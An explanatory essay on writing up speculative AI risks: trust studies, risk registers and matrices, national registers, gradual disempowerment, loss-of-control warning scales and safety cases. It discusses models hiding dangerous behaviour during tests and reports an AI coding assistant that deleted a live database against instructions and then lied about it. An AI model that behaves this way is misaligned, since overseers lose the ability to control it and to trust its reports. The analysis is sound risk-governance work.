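Writers may hesitate to admit so much doubt for fear of losing the reader's trust, but how much trust they lose seems to depend mainly on how they express the doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, 1,484,000. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a caveat that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and it could be somewhat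 higher or lower.

Across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and did not significantly change trust in its source. The caveat reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, run in a live article on the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no significant effect on readers' trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

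In the same experiments, adding only the word "estimated" to a figure did not make readers think it less certain. Halving or doubling the width of a range also made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed, so a writer whose range is unusually wide should point this out.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in twelve countries. The figure was the share of people in their seventies with COVID-19 who needed hospital care, given as 17%, with a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly lowered trust in the source, and the drop was small. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, included forecasts of deaths in the coming week,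 which are closer to the subject of a safety concern. There, a range did not significantly lower trust, but a vague caveat again lowered trust in the figure.

Studies differ on how ranges affect trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving a range around predicted COVID-19 deaths reduced general trust in scientists. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

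Some of this variation may depend on what readers already believe. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies of this question, with about 600 and 1,001 people. Participants read evidence about vaccine side effects or hurricanes, with or without a statement in words that the evidence was uncertain and why. Reading about the uncertainty lowered trust in the evidence among people who already agreed with it and raised trust among those who doubted it.

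This is encouraging for someone who has to write to a sceptical executive, but the executive may trust the writer more and still become less convinced of the danger. When the evidence was that hurricanes had become more frequent, stating the uncertainty made participants less likely to believe it, whatever they had thought beforehand.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a report on an online trial about COVID-19 vaccines, concludes that expressing unwarranted certainty can help at first but do damage in the long run. It also recommends explaining why a figure is uncertain, because a range alone can worry readers and reduce their understanding.

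### Is a number for a speculative risk false precision?

Many analysts would object to putting a number on a danger that nobody has observed. Mark Lowenthal, in an intelligence textbook that Friedman and colleagues quote, writes that a numerical probability conveys "a degree of precision that does not exist". A figure such as 5% may be little more than a feeling, and other people can copy it into a summary without the doubts that came with it.

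People who favor numbers usually reply that a vague word rests on the same feeling as a number but hides it. Kent's colleagues did not know that they disagreed until he asked them for odds, and Obama could ask his advisers why they disagreed because they had given him numbers. A number can also turn out to be wrong, and its author can learn from the error.

The experiments support this reply only in part. Percentages did not make readers rush into action, but every participant in the hostage scenario had read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. Nobody tested how readers respond to a number without that warning, which may well be lost after two or three rounds of summarising.

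The objection is strongest against very small numbers. In Friedman's survey, officials who called a statement certainly true or certainly false were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A tester who writes "0.1%" claims to be able to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100 chance, and none of these studies suggests that people can do this for an event that has never happened. The tester could more honestly write "probably below 1%".

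A range avoids some of the false precision, provided the writer explains what it means. "Between 1% and 20%" could describe the views of several people, or one person's doubts about a single estimate. The most useful range for a decision maker shows where the estimate could end up after more work. Suppose a tester thinks that two weeks of tests have a four in five chance of lowering the estimate to 1%, and a one in five chance of raising it to 21%. Today's estimate should then be the weighted average, 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. Someone who has to decide without the tests should use 5% rather than whichever end of the range is more convenient.

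Most participants in these experiments were members of the public answering online surveys. The officials were closer to real decision makers and reacted to numbers much as the public did, but none of the studies tested company executives or boards. The studies of trust also put ranges around things that someone could in principle count, such as unemployed people or deaths. It is reasonable to guess that executives would react the same way to a range around one researcher's opinion, but these studies didn't test that.

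### One sentence, three ways

The tester thought it "improbable, though far from negligible" that the model's dangerous behaviour was staying hidden during tests. That wording could mean almost anything from 1% to 30%. A better version in words would at least direct attention to the danger:

> There is a small probability that the model is hiding dangerous behaviour during tests.

Two readers could still agree with this sentence and have very different odds in mind. A number prevents that:

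> I think there is a 5% chance that the model is hiding dangerous behaviour during tests.

But a reader cannot tell whether the 5% follows from a year of work or an afternoon's. A range can show this, along with what the tester would gain from more time:

> I think there is about a 5% chance that the model is hiding dangerous behaviour during tests. I have seen only forty transcripts, all from one type of test. Two more weeks of testing would probably lower my estimate to about 1%, but could raise it to about 20%.

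## What does a risk register capture, and what does it lose?

The tester's sentence now includes an estimate, its basis and what more testing could change, but a busy decision maker may read it once and forget it. Many organisations therefore keep a risk register, which lists each risk with a description, a rating, an owner and planned measures. Unlike a memo, a register entry should come up again at later reviews. However, the tester has to fit the concern into a few short fields, which leave little space to express uncertainty.

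### Turning a worry into an entry

In NASA's *Guidelines for Risk Management* (2017), a concern is only a "candidate risk" until a review board has ruled on it. Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024), in *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, recommend describing risks in a fixed form, roughly as follows:

> Given [condition], there is a possibility of [departure] affecting [asset]. This can lead to [consequence], which threatens [objective].

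The condition is a present fact that worries someone. The departure is an unwanted event, not in the plan, that the condition makes more likely. The asset is what the event would affect, and the consequence is the state the event would leave it in. The objective is the goal the organisation might then fail to reach.

Suppose the tester had written only "I'm worried that the model is gaming our tests." In NASA's form, this might become:

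> Given that the model behaved more cautiously in transcripts where its output mentioned a possible test, there is a possibility that our safety tests will miss dangerous behaviour. We could then release a model that harms its users, which would threaten our goal of releasing only models we have shown to be safe.

A reader can check this condition against the transcripts. They can also accept that the tests might miss something without accepting that the model is deceiving anyone.

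Dezfuli and colleagues want the condition to be a fact so that the database does not fill up with "purely speculative concerns". This seems to exclude many early warnings, but one of their examples suggests a way to include them. In that example, the condition is that much of an organisation's computer infrastructure has no known means of detecting an attack, although nobody has seen signs of an attack. This gap is also a fact, so a researcher who has observed nothing unusual can still write "given that we have no test for this behaviour". The handbook has a second form for cases where nobody can describe a scenario but a measurable warning sign, such as the complexity of a design, has tended to accompany failures.

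The handbook tells writers to leave remedies out of the statement and to describe what could happen under the current plan. Otherwise they might record the delay a repair would cause instead of the danger. The tester's request for two more weeks belongs in a longer narrative that accompanies the statement, so an executive who reads only the list will not see it.

The rating depends on whose objectives the entry refers to. In *Guideline for Performing Risk Assessments*, a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Leitner (2024) gives the example of a transistor whose failure would disable an infrared detector. The instrument team would score the consequence 5 out of 5, because it would lose everything, but the same failure might score only 3 for the whole mission. Similarly, an AI company whose objectives are mostly about revenue and release dates could give a low score to a serious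 harm to the public.

Goddard also sets a minimum likelihood for the risks it formally manages. For risks to cost and schedule, the lowest rank covers 2% to 10%, so a 1% chance of ruining the budget counts as "noncredible". (Goddard handles dangers to people separately, with much lower thresholds.) Leitner adds that a risk below the minimum may still deserve study, especially when its likelihood is very uncertain. Most speculative risks are that uncertain, and a register that deletes them loses the reason to study them.

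### The arithmetic of a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid that sorts risks into categories of likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, a public list of 89 risks that could cause a national emergency, uses five categories of each. Likelihood is the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" will happen at least once in five years, or in two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. Impact combines scores for seven kinds of harm. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the impact measures.

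| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each step up the likelihood scale multiplies likelihood by five, and each step up the impact scale multiplies deaths by about five and economic cost by ten. Two risks in the same cell can therefore be very different. A 1% chance of 41 deaths and a 5% chance of 200 deaths both score 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, but the expected number of deaths is 0.41 for the first and 10 for the second, about 25 times as many. Expected economic cost can differ by up to 50 times within a cell.

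Many organisations multiply the two scores to rank their risks, and Leitner suggests choosing the pair with the highest product when a concern could have several outcomes. On scales like these, multiplication gives the wrong order. If each step on both scales means five times as much, the expected loss for a likelihood score L and an impact score I is proportional to

5^(L−1) × 5^(I−1) = 5^(L+I−2).

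A risk that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact has the same relative expected loss as one that scores 3 for both: 5⁴, or 625. But multiplying the scores gives 5 for the first risk and 9 for the second. A risk that scores 2 and 3 has a product of 6, so it also ranks above the rare catastrophe, although its expected loss is only a fifth as large. Adding the scores would put all three in the right order, because each step on either scale multiplies the expected loss by five.

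The bands at the ends of the scales have no outer limit, which is the biggest problem for scoring speculative catastrophes. A 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance both score 1 for likelihood. An accident that kills 1,500 people and one that kills 1.5 million both score 5 for deaths. Two risks in that corner of the matrix could therefore differ in expected deaths by a factor of ten million, and no way of combining the scores would show the difference.

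The tester's estimate is also hard to score. A 5% chance is exactly on the line between scores 3 and 4, and the extra tests could move it to about 1%, on the line between 2 and 3, or to 20%, well inside 4. The 5% is the chance that the model is hiding dangerous behaviour, not that anyone comes to harm. If hidden behaviour would lead to serious harm one time in ten, the likelihood of serious harm from this cause is 0.5%, which scores 2. The writer has to specify in the entry which event the likelihood refers to.

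### When a matrix does worse than chance

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, so that the more likely a risk is, the less harm it does.

A matrix with only two categories on each scale can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood runs from 0 to 100% and damage from 0 to £100 million, with dividing lines at 50% and £50 million, and that for every risk on the list, the percentage and the damage in millions add up to 75. A 37.5% chance of losing £37.5 million is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it "low", though its expected loss is about £14 million. A 10% chance of losing £65 million is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it "medium", though its expected loss is only £6.5 million. On this list, every "low" risk has a higher expected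 loss than every "medium" one, so a manager who used the matrix to choose between a low risk and a medium one would always be wrong and would do better by tossing a coin.

This list is extreme, but its pattern is common because small accidents usually happen more often than large ones. Fivefold bands limit the problem if people add the scores. The risk with the higher total then has the higher expected loss whenever the totals differ by at least two and neither risk is in an open-ended band, but the order can still be wrong when they differ by one.

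As Kaplan and Garrick argued, expected loss is not the only reasonable standard. A risk matrix at least keeps likelihood and impact separate until someone multiplies them.

### Do readers understand the grid?

Cox criticises the mathematics of risk matrices, but a matrix also has to make sense to its readers. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested this in two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in total. They asked about imaginary flood risks, using materials based on the UK register, with its fivefold likelihood bands.

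In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices: a standard one, one with square cells, or a "logarithmic" one whose cells grew larger towards the top right. They answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. People who had the text got 7.2 right on average, compared with 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for the square one and 7.75 for the logarithmic one. Only the logarithmic matrix was significantly better than the text, by only about half a question.

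The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Some participants saw the categories numbered 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups had read that each level was five times greater than the one before. Participants with the 1 to 5 labels averaged 7.6 correct answers out of 18, and those with the fivefold labels averaged 10.4. The improvement remained when the researchers left out the questions that asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could almost answer from the new labels alone.

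The choice between a matrix and text mattered less. On a combined score that included easier questions, readers of the standard and logarithmic matrices got about 14 out of 24 right, compared with 12.9 for readers of text. Putting the explanation of each category directly on the axes seemed to help readers of a matrix, but including the explanations in the text made it longer and harder to use. When both formats used fivefold labels and a separate key, readers of text did at least as well on the 18 comparisons as readers of either matrix.

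Labelling the scores 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 also corrects the multiplication, because the rare catastrophe (1 × 625) and the middling risk (25 × 25) then both score 625. The UK register makes its cells larger towards the top right but still numbers them from 1 to 5, so it uses the weaker of the two remedies.

These participants were members of the public who looked at one or two risks, and most had little experience with matrices. Executives who compare dozens of entries might benefit more from a grid. But even the best combination of format, labels and key produced only 11 correct answers out of 18, so a coloured cell is not a reliable way to explain how large a risk is. Sutherland and colleagues also warn that a label such as 625 can make a rough judgment look precise.

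### AI in national risk registers

The UK's 2025 risk register lists the "use and capability" of AI among chronic risks, meaning long-term challenges that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. The government considers the usual scoring of probability and impact less suitable for these risks, so it assesses them in a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, and AI has no cell in the register's matrix.

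In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. A minister, Dan Jarvis, replied in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

The next edition came out in July 2026, with 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, AI remains a chronic risk, though officials also consider how it affects the listed emergencies. For example, it can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. Defence Online reports seven new risks, including cyber attacks on water supplies, data infrastructure and police systems. Neither source describes an addition about losing control of an AI system.

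The government defines an acute risk, the kind that gets a cell, as a distinct event that requires an emergency response. Some AI harms don't fit that definition, but an AI system that escaped its developer's control and attacked computer networks would. By listing AI as a single chronic risk, the register groups slow changes with possible sudden disasters, so readers cannot compare the disasters with a flood or a pandemic.

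The government's rules would make it hard to write a scenario for such a disaster. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires a worst-case scenario to have a suitable basis, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. This discourages fanciful scenarios but also favours disasters that resemble earlier ones. Until 2023, the register based its pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza, because planners expected a flu plan to cover much of what other respiratory diseases would require. After COVID-19, the government began to include more varied scenarios.

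In 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced plans to consult on a separate register of AI risks across the economy. When asked in a 2026 parliamentary question how adequate risk modelling for advanced AI was, the minister Kanishka Narayan described the work of the AI Security Institute (DSIT, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes an Australian exercise in which 64 experts in AI and governance used the British method to assess five AI threats. For each threat, they estimated how severe the harm would be and how likely it was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, meaning more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic cost. They ranked wider access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks,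 as the top priority, with a likelihood of 40–50%. They put loss of control at 10–20%. Depending on the threat, between 78% and 93% of the experts called the government's measures inadequate.

The Strategist concludes that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, but the two likelihoods are for different kinds of event. The Australian figure is the chance of any harm above a fairly low threshold, while the British figure for a pandemic, 5–25%, is the chance of a catastrophe in which up to half the population falls ill. A pandemic would surely be rated much more likely if the threshold were ten deaths. The experts' estimates are also opinions about events with little precedent, and people who work on AI risk may take it more seriously than others do. The exercise did give officials a definite threat, a period and a number to dispute, which the British register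 does not give them for AI.

### How AI developers track their risks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they identify and manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

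Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, since their frameworks focus on a few familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. A concern outside those categories may have no obvious place in them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

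Stelling and colleagues assessed published commitments, so a company could score badly despite keeping a good private register, or score well on a document it ignores. They also note that risk management is newer in AI than in the industries from which they drew their criteria. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low marks are not only due to an impossible standard.

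### Keeping a low-rated entry alive

A manager with fifty entries and an hour to review them will start with the highest-scoring entries. A speculative concern may never reach the top of the list, and its writer may be tempted to raise the score to get it noticed. Leitner warns against this because managers use the scores to decide where to spend money and effort. An inflated entry takes money and effort from other risks, and colleagues who notice will trust the next entry less.

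A better way is to record how weak the evidence is and make someone return to it. The UK government gives each score a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. In the register's detailed entries, lines extending from each dot on the matrix show the uncertainty. The tester could use the remaining fields like this:

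| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | About 5% that the model is hiding dangerous behaviour |
| Confidence | Low: forty transcripts, one type of test. Two more weeks of testing could move the estimate to about 1% or 20% |
| Owner | The head of testing |
| Next review | In two weeks, before the release date becomes final |
| Evidence needed to close | Results from tests that resemble ordinary use, checked by someone outside the release team |

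Without the confidence field, a risk that someone has studied and found small could look the same as one nobody has studied. The owner needs enough authority to order the tests, and should preferably not be someone whose bonus depends on the release. The review date should come before the decision the concern could affect.

These fields are not enough if reviews become a formality, as they seem to have done when Mulloy waived the shuttle's launch constraint six times. At each review, the owner should write down what has changed since the last one. If the tests have not been done, the likelihood and confidence should stay the same, no matter how many weeks have passed without trouble.

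## How can a harm with no single event or owner be described?

The tester's register entry works because it describes a specific possible event, the release of a model whose dangerous behaviour the company's tests had missed. A diffuse risk gives the writer much less to put in the fields. Suppose engineers at a software company review every change that an AI system makes to the code. They rarely find anything, so each quarter the company cuts the share they review by a tenth. After five years they review 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the changes. If by then nobody can spot a dangerous change, the company has lost an important ability, but no one can say when that happened.

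NASA's format for a risk statement includes a departure from the plan, but here every cut was part of the plan. A rule requiring special approval for any cut of more than 20% would never have applied. A manager who looked at each cut separately could reasonably have approved all twenty, and nobody was responsible for the total.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) runs into the same trouble because it describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence. This suits biological weapons, where a capable model exists, someone releases a pathogen, and many people die. But for gradual loss of control, the event is "AI displaces human labour", which stands for years of decisions by many employers. For environmental harm from data centres, Chin fills in an event but adds that no single event triggers the harm. Chin's historical parallel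 for gradual loss of control is the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour. The crash is easy to describe, but the years in which traders handed their work over to algorithms are a closer parallel.

### Britain's list of slow risks

The British government stopped describing slow risks as events. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, was its first assessment devoted to medium- and long-term risks. It covers 26 of them in seven themes, from antimicrobial resistance to reliance on global supply chains. A typical entry has a definition, a summary of the evidence, examples of vulnerabilities and remedies, and a sketch of what might happen in the short and longer term, rather than scores for likelihood and impact. A diagram links the risk to others, including emergencies in the National Risk Register, because a chronic risk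 can make an emergency more likely or more severe.

The document also suggests an exercise in which readers pick several risks, write short scenarios where the risks combine, and trace the consequences over 20 years or more. In the government's example, AI helps criminals design better ransomware while a shortage of skilled staff leaves firms unable to defend themselves. A list of separate events would probably miss that combination.

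The AI entry concentrates on the most capable models. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and job losses, and mentions that AI might help someone design a biological weapon. It does not mention people losing control of an AI system. It also lacks the fields that keep a register entry current. For example, the government calls it "crucial" to monitor AI's influence on employment but does not say who should do so or how large a change would matter. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

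These gaps weaken the reply that Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis gave Parliament in February 2026. He did not commit to adding loss-of-control scenarios to the National Risk Register, and he pointed to the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, whose AI entry gives emergency planners no such scenario to prepare for. He added that the AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology does include loss of control. Officials had therefore described the danger, but not in the analysis they had written for businesses and local planners.

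### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues gave the best-known account of a slow loss of control in 2025, under the name "gradual disempowerment". Both *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarise it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more and more work, including management, government and culture.
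2. Organisations that use it outcompete those that keep people in charge, so reluctant leaders follow or lose their place.
3. Companies and states come to need people less as workers, taxpayers and creators.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
5. People cannot reverse the change, because they have lost the economic and political power they would need to do it.

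This kind of harm can occur even if, at every stage, each AI system does what its owner asks and each owner has a sensible reason for asking.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the account contains only feedback that makes matters worse. In it, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted, redirected or regulated new technologies. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could likewise provoke a political conflict long before AI has displaced most workers.

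A defender of the account can reply that opposition might fail. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a habit of assuming that some other system will solve the problem. One person trusts the state to regulate the economy, another trusts culture to restrain the state, and a third expects economic power to shape culture. Each assumption is reasonable alone, but all three systems are coming to rely less on people at the same time.

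This reply shows only that opposition could fail. Strikes and votes still work while employers and governments need people, so whether opposition succeeds depends largely on whether people act before the third step has gone far. Jedlička's examples give some reason to expect early resistance, though they don't show that it would be strong enough.

### Accumulative risk

A slow build-up could also end in a sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. Under this hypothesis, different AI systems cause small disruptions in different parts of society. These disruptions spread and reinforce one another, and society becomes worse at recovering until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

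Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has weakened trust in government. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity makes the model more realistic and makes it necessary to monitor thresholds and early warning signals better. That doesn't show that anyone can do this monitoring. Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of thresholds to other work and lists early warning signals among the open questions.

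Another objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. The pandemic does show how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

Jedlička makes the same complaint about this account as about gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh does mention that citizens resist surveillance, but their resistance achieves little because governments respond with more surveillance. Some negative feedback would probably be more effective. Banks, power companies and voters learn from small failures, and repairs after a disruption can leave a system stronger.

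### From a story to claims that people can check

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Gradual disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. A causal pathway can supply them by laying out a chain of steps from a present fact to the harm, where each step is a claim that could be false on its own. For gradual disempowerment, the five steps could be:

| Claim | What someone could measure | What would count against it |
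|---|---|---|
| AI takes over important decisions | The share of decisions that no person makes or reviews | People keep the final say even where AI is cheaper |
| Competition forces others to follow | Whether firms that keep people in charge lose business | Such firms do well, or laws protect them |
| Institutions need people less | The share of income from wages, and of tax from workers | New kinds of work replace the old |
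| Institutions then serve people worse | How governments that live on oil revenue treat their citizens | Oil-rich countries that remain responsive democracies |
| People cannot reverse the change | Whether organisations can still work without AI in a drill | Voters or managers successfully take decisions back |

Some of this evidence already exists. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* warns that automation could reduce income tax revenue, which is part of the third claim. Kulveit and colleagues address the fourth by discussing "rentier states", whose governments live on revenue from resources such as oil and so depend less on taxpayers. Many of these states are authoritarian, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The claim may therefore hold only where institutions were already weak.

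The last claim needs separate evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over civilisation's direction. It defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence and having no realistic means of restoring it. A survey could show that people have lost meaningful influence today without showing whether they could realistically regain it. Evidence from *Who's in Charge?* has a similar limit. The paper examines disempowerment in real chatbot conversations, which a researcher could track over time, but distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

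Separate claims also help people find out where they disagree. Suppose a writer gives the five steps probabilities of 90%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 30%, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole chain is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 5.7%.

A colleague who agrees about the first four steps but gives the last one 3% arrives at about 0.6%. The two estimates of the danger differ tenfold, and the two people now know to discuss whether the change could be reversed. These figures are invented, and the method can mislead. The product covers only one route to the harm, so a writer who splits a story into many steps can make almost any danger look negligible while ignoring the other ways it could happen.

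A pathway can also show where action is possible. Chin points out that the hazard in this case, capable general-purpose AI, is largely desirable, so most measures have to come later in the chain. A writer worried about the fifth step could ask a hospital to practise running for a day without AI, rather than ask anyone to stop developing it.

### Indications and warning

Someone has to keep looking at the measurements, and intelligence agencies have a method for this called indications and warning. American agencies developed it after the Second World War to anticipate dangers such as missile launches and troop movements. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, applies the method to AI. An indicator is a development that analysts watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening.

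The institute chose its indicators through four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts between April and October 2025, along with interviews and two crisis simulations. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. Some come with signs a monitor could look for. For instance, a system acquiring resources may make unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permission.

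Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then define a baseline and five warning levels, which run roughly as follows.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
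| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, and the harm is large and hard to contain |

The levels are hard to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that nobody could undo the deletion. As an isolated incident in real use, this belongs at level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect the behaviour with three indicators, and the case also involved concealment and harm, which are marks of level 4. The wording leaves unclear how many of those marks a case needs, and the report does not give a current level.

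The scale also relies on reported incidents, so a rise may mean only that more people are using AI or looking for incidents. If reports grow from 10 to 30 a year while use grows from one million tasks to five million, the rate has fallen from 10 per million to 6. To detect a change, an analyst needs a rate, a consistent search method, and a fixed starting point. At the software company, each quarter's cut was only 10% from the previous quarter, but the total fall from the first quarter was 88%.

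The method has failed before because its starting point shifted. In autumn 1973, Israeli military intelligence watched Egyptian and Syrian forces gather near the ceasefire lines. Analysts had come to see such activity as normal, because Egypt had held exercises there before and an alert that spring had come to nothing. They were also convinced that Egypt would not attack until it could better counter Israel's air force, so they explained away the signs and, until the last day, judged war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

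Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge three further limits for AI. Loss of control might happen in ways that aren't on the list, dangerous systems might already be in wide use by level 4, and AI might act faster than people can respond.

A more basic problem is that the scale could miss gradual disempowerment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system evades its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people slowly hand over decisions. All seven indicators concern how an AI system behaves, so the scale could stay at level 0 even if a government let obedient and honest AI systems make every important decision.

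### Who watches the total?

Outside reviewers have also found it easier to start with misbehaving systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, limited the assessment to "rogue deployments", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

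Those questions fit cases with a suspect and an act, but not AI that undermines human control indirectly, perhaps by becoming so useful that people stop checking its work. This kind of harm was outside the pilot's scope. A four-week assessment could hardly have measured it, because the evidence would be a trend over years.

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. This could help with what Kasirzadeh calls the "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps between them. But sharing data is not enough if nobody is responsible for the combined result. One body could report falling wages and another falling trust, and each could treat the other's finding as outside its responsibility.

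It is often more practical to give an owner to the measurement than to the harm. No one at the software company can be responsible for the future of human control, but the head of engineering can be responsible for the share of changes that people review. After three quarters of cuts, a worried engineer could write:

> In January our engineers reviewed every change the AI system made to our code. They now review 73%. If we keep cutting at this rate, they will review about 12% five years after we began. No cut has caused a failure that we know of, but our engineers may lose the ability to spot a dangerous change before anyone notices they are losing it. I think there is about a 20% chance of this within two years, but that is a guess because nobody has tested them. I ask the head of engineering to report each quarter what share of changes engineers review, compared with January, and to check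 whether reviewers still find faults we plant.

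## How can a concern be set out as a structured argument?

The head of engineering might reply to that message that the company also runs automatic tests on every change. Most organisations have reasons for thinking their product is safe but often leave them unwritten, so a critic has nothing definite to disagree with. A safety case sets those reasons out as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. Britain extended it to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

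### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

The notations that engineers use for safety cases grew out of work by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 described the parts of an everyday argument. Suppose someone claims that a bridge will hold a lorry because it held a heavier one last week. The fact that it held the heavier lorry is the data. The warrant is the rule that connects the data to the claim, in this case that a bridge can hold less weight than it has already held. Backing, such as what engineers know about steel, supports the warrant. A qualifier ("almost certainly") shows how strong the conclusion is, and a rebuttal ("unless the flood has damaged it") is a condition under which the conclusion fails.

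Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) reduces this to three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence, such as a test result, supports it. An argument, in a narrower sense than usual, is the step that connects evidence or several smaller claims to a larger claim, similar to Toulmin's warrant. A safety case also needs a context, because a model that is safe on its developer's website may not be safe once anyone can download and alter it.

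The company that employs the tester from the first section might argue like this:

- Claim 1: The model will refuse dangerous requests after release.
  - Context: Customers use the model through our website and cannot alter it.
  - Argument: If the model refuses dangerous requests in realistic tests, it will refuse them in ordinary use.
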